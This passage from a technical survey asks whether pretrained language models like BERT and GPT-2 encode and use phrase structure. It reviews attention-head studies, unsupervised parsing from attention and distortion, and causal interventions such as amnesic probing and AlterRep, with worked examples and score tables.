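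The intervention may also look weaker than it is because *window* is the last word of the subject phrase, *The woman by the window*. If GPT-2 stores information about a phrase at its last word, as grammar-trained models do, a head restricted to *window* could still pick up information about *woman*. Sentences such as *By the window, the woman is* would avoid this problem, because the state at *window* cannot contain information about a later word.

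### The same sentence under both kinds of head

To see where the two kinds of head differ, take *The keys to the cabinet open doors*. Each row of this table joins two neighbouring parts of the sentence into a larger phrase. The arrows run from the later word to the earlier one, as they must under next-word prediction. Dependency links follow Universal Dependencies, and single words count as phrases:

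| Parts being joined | Syntax head | Boundary-linking head |
|---|---|---|
| The + keys | keys → The | keys → The |
| the + cabinet | cabinet → the | cabinet → the |
| to + the cabinet | cabinet → to | cabinet → to |
| The keys + to the cabinet | cabinet → keys | cabinet → keys |
| open + doors | doors → open | doors → open |
| The keys to the cabinet + open doors | open → keys | doors → cabinet |

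A syntax head links the main words of the two parts, while a boundary-linking head links their last words. In English the main word of a short phrase is often also its last, so five of the six links are the same. They differ only in the final row, where *keys* is the main word of the subject but *cabinet* is its last. A head that scores well on determiners or objects could therefore be either kind. Subjects with a modifier after the noun are a much better test.

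The overlap depends on the annotation scheme and on counting single words as phrases. The version of the treebank that Clark and colleagues used links *to* to *keys* and *cabinet* to *to*, which removes one of the five matches. If single words didn't count as phrases, a boundary-linking head would make only two links in this sentence, from *cabinet* to *keys* and from *doors* to *cabinet*.

The evidence for the two kinds of head also differs:

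| | Syntax heads | Boundary-linking heads |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers found them | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Pythia, translation encoders | GPT-style models trained on artificial grammars |
| What they link | a word and its head word | the last tokens of two phrases |
| Direction | either way in BERT, backwards in GPT-2 and Pythia | backwards |
| Coverage | strong for some relations, weak for others | several levels of the grammar, with different heads for different levels |
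| Correction for position | comparison with the best fixed offset | subtraction of the average weight at each distance |
| Evidence of use | pruning, training penalties and redirected attention, with mixed results | no interventions |

For all but one of the relations that Clark and colleagues list, BERT's best attention head attends from the dependent to its head word. They think this is because a word has only one head word but may have many dependents. GPT-2 often can't do this because it can't attend to later words, so *The* cannot attend to *keys*. Word order rather than grammar determines the direction of each link, so Aoyama and Wilcox had to count links from head word to dependent as well. Word order also limits what an attention head can help predict. A link from *open* back to *keys* exists only once *open* is in the input, so it can help predict *doors* but not the form of the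 verb.

Syntax heads do worst on relations that often join long phrases. For adverbial clauses, the best head in BERT-large was right 26.6 per cent of the time, well above the positional baseline of 10.2 per cent but far below the scores for objects and determiners. The structural probe also did poorly on adverbial clauses. A dynamic-programming parser needs links between large phrases as much as between small ones, so if pretrained models parse this way, something other than these heads must supply many of the links.

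The two corrections for position also support different kinds of claim. An accuracy of 87 per cent means that a head picks out the right word in most sentences. But accuracy counts only the largest weight, so a head that put 60 per cent of its weight on the previous word and 40 per cent on the subject would not count as finding the subject. Subtracting the average weight at each distance would detect that head, but it can also detect a slight tendency that appears only across thousands of examples. The boundary results of Allen-Zhu and Li therefore do not imply that a head reliably finds the right boundary in any one string.

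### Measuring boundary attention on English

None of the studies cited here reports the boundary measurement for a pretrained model. The measurement would not be hard to run, since the Penn Treebank already marks where every phrase ends. GPT-2 or Pythia would give the most direct comparison, because they predict the next word, as the grammar-trained models did.

English needs a stricter correction than the artificial grammars. Phrases often end in nouns, so a head that favours nouns would seem to favour phrase boundaries. One remedy is to subtract the average weight between words of the same classes at the same distance:

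```
excess(j → i)  =  weight(j → i)  −  average weight over pairs with the same distance
                                     and the same two word classes
```

Suppose a head at *doors* puts a weight of 0.12 on *cabinet*, while nouns on average put 0.05 on a noun two places back. The excess is 0.07. Researchers would average this excess over many sentences and compare pairs that end adjacent phrases with pairs that do not.

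Researchers would also have to deal with tokens that absorb attention. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to a marker that separates pieces of text. Clark and colleagues think heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply, because changing this attention hardly affects the output. Leaving out such tokens, along with punctuation, and rescaling the remaining weights would keep them from distorting the averages. English phrases lack fixed levels like those of cfg3, so researchers could group them by length instead.

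The most informative sentences would be those where the two kinds of link differ. If the excess were large from *doors* to *cabinet* as well as from *open* to *keys*, GPT-2 would have something like boundary-linking heads as well as syntax heads. If it were large only from *open* to *keys*, the similarity between the two kinds of model would not extend to how they combine phrases. An untrained GPT-2 would provide a baseline, and a network trained on text from an English PCFG would show how strong the pattern is when the phrases come from a known grammar. Even a clear excess would only be correlational evidence, so the last step would be to block those links and see whether the model's predictions change as they would under a wrong parse.

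## Can phrase trees be read off a pretrained model without annotated data?

A probe trained on annotated trees may score well partly because of what it learned from the annotation. Several researchers have therefore used a fixed formula instead of a trained probe to compute phrase trees from a pretrained model's attention weights or hidden states. On English, many of these trees match the Penn Treebank only about as well as a rule that ignores the words and always branches to the right. But they get different phrases right than the rule does, which suggests that the model contains information about phrases.

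### Splitting a sentence where attention changes

In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) noticed that words in the same phrase often spread their attention over the sentence in similar ways. They used this to build a simple parser that measures how much each word's attention differs from its neighbour's, splits the sentence where the difference is largest, and repeats this within each part.

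For a given head, a word's attention distribution is the set of weights it puts on the words of the sentence. Kim and colleagues used two distances between the distributions P and Q of neighbouring words:

```
Hellinger         HEL(P, Q)  =  √( ½ × sum over w of ( √P(w) − √Q(w) )² )

Jensen–Shannon    JSD(P, Q)  =  √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )     with M = (P + Q) / 2
                  KL(A‖B)    =  sum over w of  A(w) × log( A(w) / B(w) )
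```

Both attention distances are zero when the two words attend identically. For hidden states r and s, the distances tested were the sum of the differences |r_k − s_k|, the straight-line distance √(Σ (r_k − s_k)²), and a measure based on the cosine. The attention distances gave better trees than the hidden-state distances for seven of the eight models.

Suppose that a head has these weights for *The keys open old doors*, where each row is one word's distribution:

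```
          The    keys   open   old    doors
The       0.40   0.40   0.10   0.05   0.05
keys      0.30   0.50   0.10   0.05   0.05
open      0.05   0.15   0.40   0.10   0.30
old       0.05   0.05   0.10   0.40   0.40
doors     0.05   0.05   0.20   0.30   0.40

Hellinger distances:   The | keys  0.08     keys | open  0.46
                       open | old  0.34     old | doors  0.11
```

The largest distance is between *keys* and *open*, so the sentence splits there. Within *open old doors*, the larger distance is after *open*. This gives the correct tree, [[The keys] [open [old doors]]].

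A model with 12 layers of 12 heads allows 348 ways to compute these distances, counting the average over each layer's heads as an extra head. Kim and colleagues used annotated validation sentences to pick the best way for each model, so their method still uses some annotated data.

### How much comes from branching to the right

English trees lean to the right because verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of their parser with this tendency built in. It adds a bonus to each distance that shrinks from left to right:

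```
biased d_i  =  d_i  +  λ × average distance × ( 1 − (i − 1) / (m − 1) )
```

Here m is the number of gaps between words, and they set λ to 1.5. In the example, the bonus is 0.37 for the first gap and falls to zero for the last, so the distances become 0.45, 0.71, 0.46 and 0.11. The tree stays the same. If all four distances had been equal, the bonus would have produced a fully right-branching tree.

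These are the unlabelled F1 scores on the Penn Treebank, averaged over sentences. XLNet is a model pretrained to predict the words of a text in shuffled order.

| Source of the tree | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 42.3 |
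| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 | 46.7 |
| XLNet-base with random weights | about 20 | – |
| Random trees | 18.1 | – |
| Left-branching trees | 8.7 | – |
| Right-branching trees | 39.4 | – |

Pretraining doubles XLNet-base's score. Without the bias, XLNet-base is the only model that beats right-branching trees, and it does so by less than a point. Adding the bias raises scores by 3 to 10 points. BERT-base gains 10 points, out of the 24 by which its biased trees beat random ones. These gains are not due to the bias alone, because Kim and colleagues chose the layer, head and distance again for the biased version.

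The percentage of phrases recovered shows what the bias contributes:

| Phrase type | Right-branching | XLNet-base | XLNet-base with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 24 | 56 | 53 |
| Adverb phrase | 38 | 68 | 74 |
| Adjective phrase | 27 | 47 | 49 |
| Prepositional phrase | 42 | 38 | 58 |
| Verb phrase | 71 | 26 | 50 |
| Subordinate clause | 68 | 35 | 62 |

Verb phrases and subordinate clauses often run to the end of the sentence, so a right-branching tree includes many of them by default. Trees built from XLNet's attention recover few of these, but a much larger share of noun, adjective and adverb phrases, which tend to be short. Some of that success may depend on particular words. Kim and colleagues inspected the attention patterns by hand and found that words such as *ago*, *too* and *far* stood out from their neighbours, which helps the algorithm find adverb phrases.

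In autoregressive models, attention distances can favour right-branching trees even without the bonus. Suppose a GPT-2 head spreads its weight evenly over the current word and all earlier ones. The first word puts all its weight on itself, the second puts ½ on each of two words, the third puts ⅓ on each of three, and so on. In a five-word sentence, the Hellinger distances between the attention distributions of neighbouring words are 0.54, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.32. These distances shrink from left to right regardless of the words, so the algorithm returns a right-branching tree.

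GPT-2 medium's treebank score has a different source, since its trees contain only 21 per cent of the verb phrases. Its trees are more like the right-branching tree on MNLI, a collection of shorter sentences whose reference trees come from an automatic parser. There it recovered 61 per cent of verb phrases and 32 per cent of noun phrases, not far from the right-branching tree's 75 and 28. GPT-2 medium's MNLI score of 49.1 was the highest of any model without the bias, but the right-branching tree scored 51.9. Much of GPT-2 medium's score on MNLI may come from its restriction to earlier words.

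### Choosing heads without annotated trees

*Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2020) removed the last use of annotation by ranking attention heads using only raw sentences. For each head, it found the lowest-scoring tree for each sentence, where a phrase scores low if its words have similar attention distributions. Picking the heads with the lowest-scoring trees would have favoured heads with no information about phrases, because every tree scores zero when all words have the same attention distribution.

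They therefore subtracted the distance between the two parts of each split, to reward splits between words that attend differently. This caused the opposite problem. The best score now went to heads whose words each attend to themselves or to the next word, because then all the distributions differ. Weighting each phrase by its length balanced the two effects:

```
cost(i, j)  =  (words in phrase / words in sentence)
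               ×  ( within(i, j)  +  min over k of [ cost(i, k) + cost(k+1, j) − between(i, k, j) ] )
```

Here *within* is the average distance between the attention distributions of words in the phrase, and *between* is the average distance across a split after word k. Li and colleagues kept at least the top 30 heads, cutting off the list where the cost rose most sharply. They parsed each sentence with every remaining head and merged the trees into one.

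With no added bias and no annotated trees, this method gave F1 scores of 42.7 for XLNet-base, 42.1 for RoBERTa-base and 37.1 for BERT-base. GPT-2 scored only 27.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 attending only to earlier words, which makes it hard to rank its attention heads.

The ranking contributed little. Over all eight models, the selected heads scored 36.9 on average, compared with 35.1 for using every head. A related parser that chose its heads with annotated trees averaged 43.3.

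Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, found an even larger effect of head selection. Their parser splits a phrase where the words on the two sides attend to each other least. With BERT-base frozen, it scored 50.9 using the average of three heads picked on annotated sentences. Averaging all 144 heads gave 39.6, no better than right-branching trees. But they report that a single annotated tree is enough to choose the heads well. A parser can hardly learn English grammar from one tree, so the annotation mainly helps to locate information already in BERT.

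### A grammar trained on the extracted trees

Li and colleagues also examined what grammar their extracted trees follow. They trained a neural PCFG, a probabilistic grammar whose rule probabilities come from a small neural network, on treebank sentences paired with these trees. The trees have no phrase names, so the grammar had to learn its own nonterminals and word classes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of grammar on the hand-annotated trees, also without phrase names. They then matched each learned symbol to the treebank label it most often coincided with.

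| Source of the trees | Word classes correct (%) | Rules correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand annotation | 66.1 | 46.2 |
| XLNet-base | 67.7 | 26.1 |
| XLNet-large | 65.8 | 27.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 65.7 | 27.2 |
| BERT-base | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| BERT-large | 64.0 | 22.3 |

The grammars' agreement on word classes is weak evidence about the trees, because a hidden Markov model gets 62.7 per cent of the classes right without using phrases. It learns only which word classes tend to follow each other. The rules are a better test, and on these the grammars from extracted trees are a little over half as accurate as the one from annotated trees.

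In the trees that these grammars assign to sentences, short noun phrases are mostly right, but larger phrases are often wrong. The grammars frequently group a past-tense verb with the noun phrase before it, or a preposition with the verb before it. In *The guests looked at the doors*, these mistakes would produce the phrase *The guests looked* or *looked at*, where the treebank has *looked at the doors* and *at the doors*. The phrase *looked at* is defensible, because the two words often work as a single verb. But both mistakes join adjacent words, which is what we would expect if attention mostly reflects proximity.

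### Disturbing the sentence

Linguists identify phrases by manipulating sentences. If a group of words can be replaced by a pronoun, stand alone as an answer, or move elsewhere in the sentence, it is probably a phrase. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, applied similar tests to frozen masked models. Instead of judging whether the new sentence is grammatical, they measured how much the hidden states change. For *the cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet are rusty*, the tests are:

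| Test | New input | Where they measure the change |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The keys to ___ are rusty | the words around the gap |
| Removing the context | ___ the cabinet ___ | *the cabinet* |
| Movement to the front | the cabinet, The keys to, are rusty | all the words |
| Movement to the end | The keys to, are rusty, the cabinet | all the words |

The change, or distortion, is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new states, divided by the number of words measured. A real phrase should cause little distortion. Longer word sequences tend to have lower distortion whether or not they are phrases, so Li and Lu rescaled the scores among sequences of the same length. They then used the CKY algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total rescaled score.

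Li and Lu's method had an F1 between 46.7 and 49.0 on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They added no right-branching bias and used annotated trees only to choose the layer. With BERT-base, the method recovered 65 per cent of noun phrases and 74 per cent of prepositional phrases, but only 39 per cent of verb phrases. All the tests contributed to the score. Without the movement test, BERT-base's F1 dropped from 49.0 to 40.9.

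The method builds in more linguistic knowledge than comparing attention distributions does, because its tests are based on what linguists mean by a phrase. It may also detect something other than parsing. Li and Lu attribute the good results for noun and prepositional phrases to the fact that the meaning of these phrases usually depends little on context. A model that represented such meanings separately could pass the tests without computing how the phrases fit together.

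### Higher scores from trained parsers

The best scores without annotated trees now come from methods that train a parser on raw text. In *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing*, Wang and Utiyama (2024) continued training BERT and RoBERTa to give each phrase in a predicted tree a short binary code. The training makes codes more similar for identical word sequences and less similar for different ones. F1 reached 57.4 with BERT and 62.4 with RoBERTa. However, average F1 ranged from 35.2 to 62.4 across the training objectives they compared, and one objective sometimes produced only right-branching trees. Because the final score depends heavily on the added training, it is a poor measure of what the pretrained model already contained.

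Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, trained neural PCFGs with help from paraphrases. If someone rewords a sentence, meaningful phrases are more likely to survive intact than arbitrary word sequences. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write paraphrases, and then rewarded trees by this score:

```
score(tree)  =  sum over phrases s of   F(s) × log( N / N(s) )
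```

F(s) is based on how often s appears in the paraphrases, N is the number of sentences in the collection, and N(s) is how many of them contain s. The logarithm reduces the weight of common word sequences. The grammars scored between 63.6 and 66.9 on English. GPT-4o-mini itself scored 36.2 when Chen and colleagues asked it to write out the brackets, which is lower than the score for a right-branching tree. That task tests whether the model can describe a parse on request, which may have little to do with the structure in its hidden states.

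*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, July 2026) raised the score to 68.1. Its grammar represents each symbol as a vector and computes rule probabilities with a fixed mathematical operation that treats parent and child differently. It has far fewer parameters for scoring rules than earlier neural PCFGs. The model that scored 68.1 was trained with the paraphrase objective, and training on raw sentences alone gave 64.6.

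Their comparison table covers parsers back to 2018, with scores from 37.4 upwards, but leaves out the methods that use a frozen model's attention or distortion. Adding some of those shows the gap:

| Method | What training changes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | nothing | 39.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, XLNet-base without bias | nothing | 40.1 |
| Li and colleagues, XLNet-base | nothing | 42.7 |
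| Li and Lu, BERT-base | nothing | 49.0 |
| Zeng and Xiong, BERT-base with three chosen heads | nothing | 50.9 |
| Wang and Utiyama, RoBERTa-base | the pretrained model and an added layer | 62.4 |
| Yamaki and colleagues, raw text only | a new grammar | 64.6 |
| Yamaki and colleagues, with paraphrases | a new grammar | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary tree | – | 84.3 |

Only methods that leave the model unchanged give direct evidence of what it learned from pretraining. The 64.6 result shows that a suitable grammar can recover many treebank phrases from raw sentences without a pretrained language model. A good tree from a trained parser may therefore come from the text and the parser's design rather than from pretraining.

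### What a score near 50 means

All these methods split every phrase in two, but treebank phrases can have three or more parts, so the best possible binary trees score only 84.3. Random trees score 18.1. BERT-base scores 49.0 with the distortion method, nearly halfway between random trees and that maximum.

The branching of English explains some scores only in part. XLNet-base without the bias and a right-branching tree have almost the same F1, yet XLNet finds more than twice as many noun phrases and fewer than half as many verb phrases. Li and Lu also applied their method to a multilingual BERT in eight other languages and scored between 39.1 for Hungarian and 53.3 for Polish. In each language, this is at least 15 points above the better of the left- and right-branching scores that Yamaki and colleagues report. The margin is larger than in English, where right-branching trees do unusually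 well.

A low score could also mean that the formula misses much of what the states contain. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing their fixed distances with a linear function trained on annotated trees. The F1 for XLNet-base rose to 65.1, compared with 41.2 for the same network with random weights. A trained probe can therefore extract much more phrase structure than the fixed distances can.

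But a model can get a moderate F1 without working out how a whole sentence fits together. For *The keys to the cabinet are rusty*, the binary tree [[The keys] [[to [the cabinet]] [are rusty]]] scores 80 when the full sentence is not counted as a phrase. It contains four of the reference tree's five phrases and one wrong one, *to the cabinet are rusty*. The phrase it misses, *The keys to the cabinet*, shows which noun the verb agrees with. High scores on noun phrases and low scores on verb phrases are consistent with a model whose attention groups nearby words well. Much of that grouping could come from word classes and proximity, and a baseline with only those two kinds of information would help show how much.

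Another possibility is that the models build consistent phrases that differ from the treebank's. Li and colleagues give this as a reason not to use annotated trees to select attention heads, since that favours heads that follow the annotators' conventions. Some indirect support comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained eight copies of each of five types of neural PCFG and found almost no correlation between the probability a copy gave a sentence and how well it parsed that sentence. The average correlations for the five types ranged from −0.01 to 0.11. If grammars can predict text about equally well with different trees, there is no strong reason to expect a language model to learn the treebank's.

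Still, disagreement with the treebank is not evidence that a model uses another grammar. Such evidence would require finding the same unusual phrases across models and showing that changing them alters the predictions as the proposed grammar implies. Without these tests, the safest conclusion is that pretrained attention and hidden states correlate with treebank phrases, most strongly with short ones.

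### Trying the methods where the tree is known

The four studies of frozen models discussed here tested their methods only on natural language. Testing on artificial grammars such as cfg3f would remove the uncertainty about conventions, because a tree that differed from the grammar's would be wrong.

However, these methods could fail on a grammar-trained model that does parse. In Allen-Zhu and Li's uniform-attention model, the attention weights don't depend on the tokens, so attention distances would give the same tree for every string of a given length, even though a linear probe can decode the correct trees. Distances between hidden states might work better.

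Boundary-linking heads cause a different problem because they violate the algorithm's assumption that words in the same phrase attend similarly. In the nine-token example from cfg3f, tokens 3 to 5 form an N8. At position 5, where the phrase ends, such a head attends to position 2, the end of the previous phrase. It would not be expected to do so at position 4, which is inside the phrase. The algorithm could therefore split the phrase between tokens 4 and 5.

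The distortion tests would also need changes. In English, one word can replace a whole noun phrase, but every cfg3f phrase above the lowest level has at least four tokens, so replacing one with a single mask violates the grammar. Swapping it for another phrase with the same nonterminal would be a fairer test.

The imitation English of Zhao and colleagues would be a better place to start, because its phrases vary in length as real ones do and its sentences have known trees. Their network is a masked model, as the distortion method requires, so researchers could run the method unchanged on it and on RoBERTa, using the same generated sentences. The inside-outside algorithm's score of 81.6 would give a rough upper limit, after adjusting for the restriction to binary trees. Finding short phrases but missing long ones in both networks would suggest a shared limitation. Comparing the method's trees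 with those from a trained probe would then help to show whether the networks don't represent the longer phrases or the method fails to find them.

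## Do pretrained models use the syntax that probes find?

A model could store a parse tree without using it to predict words. To test whether a model uses syntactic information, researchers change its internal states and measure how its predictions change. These causal interventions show that some syntactic information affects the predictions of BERT and a few next-word models. They also show that a probe can find information at a layer where that information has almost no effect on predictions.

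### How information can be idle

Unused information can easily build up in a transformer's states, because each layer adds its output to the state it receives. Information that an early layer used can stay in the state up to the final layer, even if no later layer uses it.

Training a probe also doesn't favour the directions that the model uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary linear probes with probes restricted to directions that strongly affect the model's output. The restricted probes were slightly less accurate at detecting a concept (a median of 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8). But adding their directions to the model's states steered its text better, by a median of 118 per cent in Gemma and 17 per cent in Llama. The models therefore made little use of part of what the ordinary probes had learned.

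*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether a structural probe and the model succeed on the same sentences. The probe succeeded if it found the critical link in a grammatical sentence, and the model succeeded if it scored that sentence higher than an ungrammatical one. For most models, one succeeded and the other failed in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases. We would expect 50 per cent if the two were unrelated and either was right half the time.

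### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT-base needs a property by deleting it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the states, then removed the part of each state that the classifier used. For a single direction w of length 1, the new state is

```
h′  =  h − (w · h) w

w = (0.6, 0.8),  h = (3, 1):    w · h = 2.6    h′ = (1.44, −1.08)    w · h′ = 0
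```

They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then gave the resulting last-layer states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

These are the results for masked words, in per cent. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 57.

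| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

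Parts of speech clearly matter. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34. The dependency result is uninformative because removing 820 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional states left nothing to predict from, and the random control did equally badly.

The last two rows are the most relevant to the comparison with grammar-trained models, which store their nonterminals at phrase boundaries. A linear probe correctly classified whether a word ended a phrase 83 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for guessing, but deleting this information lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 1.5 points. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible in the input, the deletion raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0 to 94.3 per cent.

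BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, though. Deleting information about where phrases end from one layer, then running the remaining layers, had the largest effect at layer 6 of 12. Allen-Zhu and Li apply their ancestor probe to the last layer, so some of what it decodes could also be left over from earlier computation.

The dependency result has since improved. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, replaced the repeated classifiers with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. LEACE also removes few directions, and its designers proved that it removes all linear information about the label. These are BERT's word accuracies with the word visible, starting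 from 94.1 per cent:

| Removal method | Dependency label | Random control | Fine part of speech | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal reduced performance more than removing either property. With the newer methods, removing dependency labels lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, while random removal has almost no effect. This is much better evidence that BERT uses something related to dependency labels, though the effect is far smaller than the original drop of 87 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test for phrase boundaries.

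The labels also overlap with parts of speech, so removing them removes some part-of-speech information. Elazar and colleagues tried to control for such losses by giving the correct labels back and retraining the output layer. With mean projection, this restored accuracy completely. But they acknowledge that the retrained layer could use the labels to make up for other information that the removal destroyed.

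### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Deleting information shows whether a model depends on it, but not whether the model uses it as the grammar requires. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested for such use with AlterRep, which changes a property instead of deleting it.

In *The keys that the guard wants ___ rusty*, the missing verb is outside the relative clause *that the guard wants*, so it has to agree with *keys*. If BERT follows the grammar, a state at the gap that wrongly indicates the verb is inside the clause should make BERT more likely to choose *is*, to agree with *guard*.

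AlterRep first finds eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It splits the state into its components along these directions and a remainder, then gives every component the same sign:

```
remainder  =  h − sum over w of (w · h) w

inside     =  remainder + α × sum over w of |w · h| w
outside    =  remainder − α × sum over w of |w · h| w
```

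Each w has length 1, and α, which sets the strength of the edit, was 4 in the main experiments. With only two directions and a state of three numbers, the calculation might look like this:

```
w₁ = (1, 0, 0)     w₂ = (0, 1, 0)     h = (−1, 0.5, 3)

remainder = (0, 0, 3)     inside = (4, 2, 3)     outside = (−4, −2, 3)
```

The original state falls on the "outside" side of the first direction and the "inside" side of the second. After either edit, it falls on the same side of both. The third number, which stands for everything else in the state, stays the same.

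Ravfogel and colleagues edited the state at the gap in one layer, ran the later layers as usual, and compared the probabilities of *is* and *are*. They measured error as the wrong verb's share of the two probabilities. If *are* were correct and BERT gave *is* 0.04 and *are* 0.46, the error would be 0.04/0.50, or 8 per cent, which was BERT-base's average before any edit. In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, editing the state to represent the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Editing it to represent the verb as outside the clause lowered the error by at most 2 points, but the error was already low. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, this second edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

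Only edits to the middle layers, 5 to 8, had effects in the predicted direction, although a probe could find the clause boundaries in every layer. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions produced small changes that did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so BERT seems to represent the different types in partly the same way.

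The training sentences helped rule out other explanations. Their verbs were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, and the same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses.

The edit may have made BERT favour the nearest noun, which could explain part of the effect without a change of parse. In *The keys that open the cabinet ___ rusty*, even a verb inside the clause would have *keys* as its subject, so a change of parse should not make BERT predict *is*. The same is true of three of the five clause types. A rise in errors for those three types would support the nearest-noun explanation, but the main results average over all five. Separate results for each type would help to settle this.

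### Giving an ambiguous sentence its other parse

In *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*, both *was* and *were* are grammatical. With *was*, the dog begins a new clause. With *were*, the woman saw that the boy and the dog were falling. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used such sentences in *What if This Modified That?* to test whether changing the parse in BERT's states changes the word it predicts.

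They trained probes to predict tree distances or depths, then adjusted the states of a sentence in many small steps until the probe's output matched one of the two parses:

```
new state  =  state − step size × gradient of loss( probe(state), chosen parse )
```

The probe stays fixed, and the gradient indicates how to change each number in the state to bring the probe's output closer to the chosen parse. The edited states then pass through the rest of the network.

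In a version of BERT-large trained to fill in masked words, edits based on a three-layer distance probe changed the model's predictions to fit the parse. Editing any layer from 4 to 21 toward the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than editing it toward the singular parse did. A second set of 60 sentences, such as *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*, gave similar results. In that example, the gap needs a subject such as *she* if *the vet* is the object of *scratched*, but an adverb such as *immediately* fits if *the vet* is the subject of *ran*. Edits based on depth probes had no consistent effect, even though those probes also predicted the treebank annotation well.

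Tucker and colleagues edited layers of a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, but the model seemed not to respond to the parse they chose. For *The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?*, its answer depended more on which layer they edited than on which parse they chose. They suggested that this model might not use the syntax that the probes detected.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, proposed another explanation. If the states contain two copies of the tree, the probe might use one while the model uses the other. Editing the probe's copy would then not change the model's output, even if the model relies on syntax.

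They first checked whether the two halves of a BERT state duplicate information about the word's depth in the tree. They estimated that the first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about depth, the second 2.6 and the full state 2.7. If the halves had none of this information in common, the full state would have contained 4.8.

To make a probe use every copy, they hid a random part of the state at each training step (dropout). These probes predicted trees slightly less accurately, but their edits had larger effects. The edits now affected the question-answering BERT on all three sets of ambiguous sentences, most strongly on ones like *The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?* Depth probes also worked on the masked-word model.

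The first negative result was therefore probably a false negative, although redundancy may not fully explain it. The later study also used smaller BERT models and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Even without dropout, the longer training made some effects larger.

Tucker and colleagues also used the edits to correct mistakes. They wrote 288 questions about sentences such as *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green*, where the plural verb shows that the keys were green. Editing the states towards the correct parse improved the answers. Millière considers such corrections evidence that a model can misrepresent a feature, because correcting the feature's value improves the model's predictions.

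No probe had any effect on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This may be due more to the test than to the models. On the ambiguous sentences, both models always predicted that the second sentence followed. On a separate set with known answers, one model always gave that answer, and the other was already right 99 per cent of the time.

### Editing the sentence instead

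Editing a state may change more than the researchers intended. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues avoided this by editing the input. Their program took real Spanish sentences, changed the gender or number of a noun, and used the dependency tree to correct the words that agree with it. *El programador talentoso*, "the talented programmer", becomes *la programadora talentosa*. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 edited sentences to be correct.

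This tests whether a property affects the states, not whether the model uses it. The results also suggest that ordinary probes can mislead. A probe that predicted gender from the state of a whole sentence was over 90 per cent accurate on the original sentences, but only about 60 per cent once the data included the edited versions. It had apparently relied on other words that tend to occur with men or women.

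Amini and colleagues also found that adding a single direction to a word's state can reproduce much of the effect of changing gender in the sentence itself. They computed this direction by averaging the difference between the states of masculine and feminine versions, then added it to the state of a masked word. For masked determiners, this reduced the gap between the model's predictions and those for the truly edited sentence from 4.85 to 0.67 on their scale.

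Gender is much simpler than a parse tree, but a similar experiment is possible for trees. Adding a comma after *signed* in *After the politician signed the bill was ready* shows that *the bill* starts a new clause, without changing any words. Researchers could compare the comma's average effect with the direction found by a syntactic probe. They would have to separate the effect of the changed parse from that of the comma itself, for instance by also adding commas that don't change the parse.

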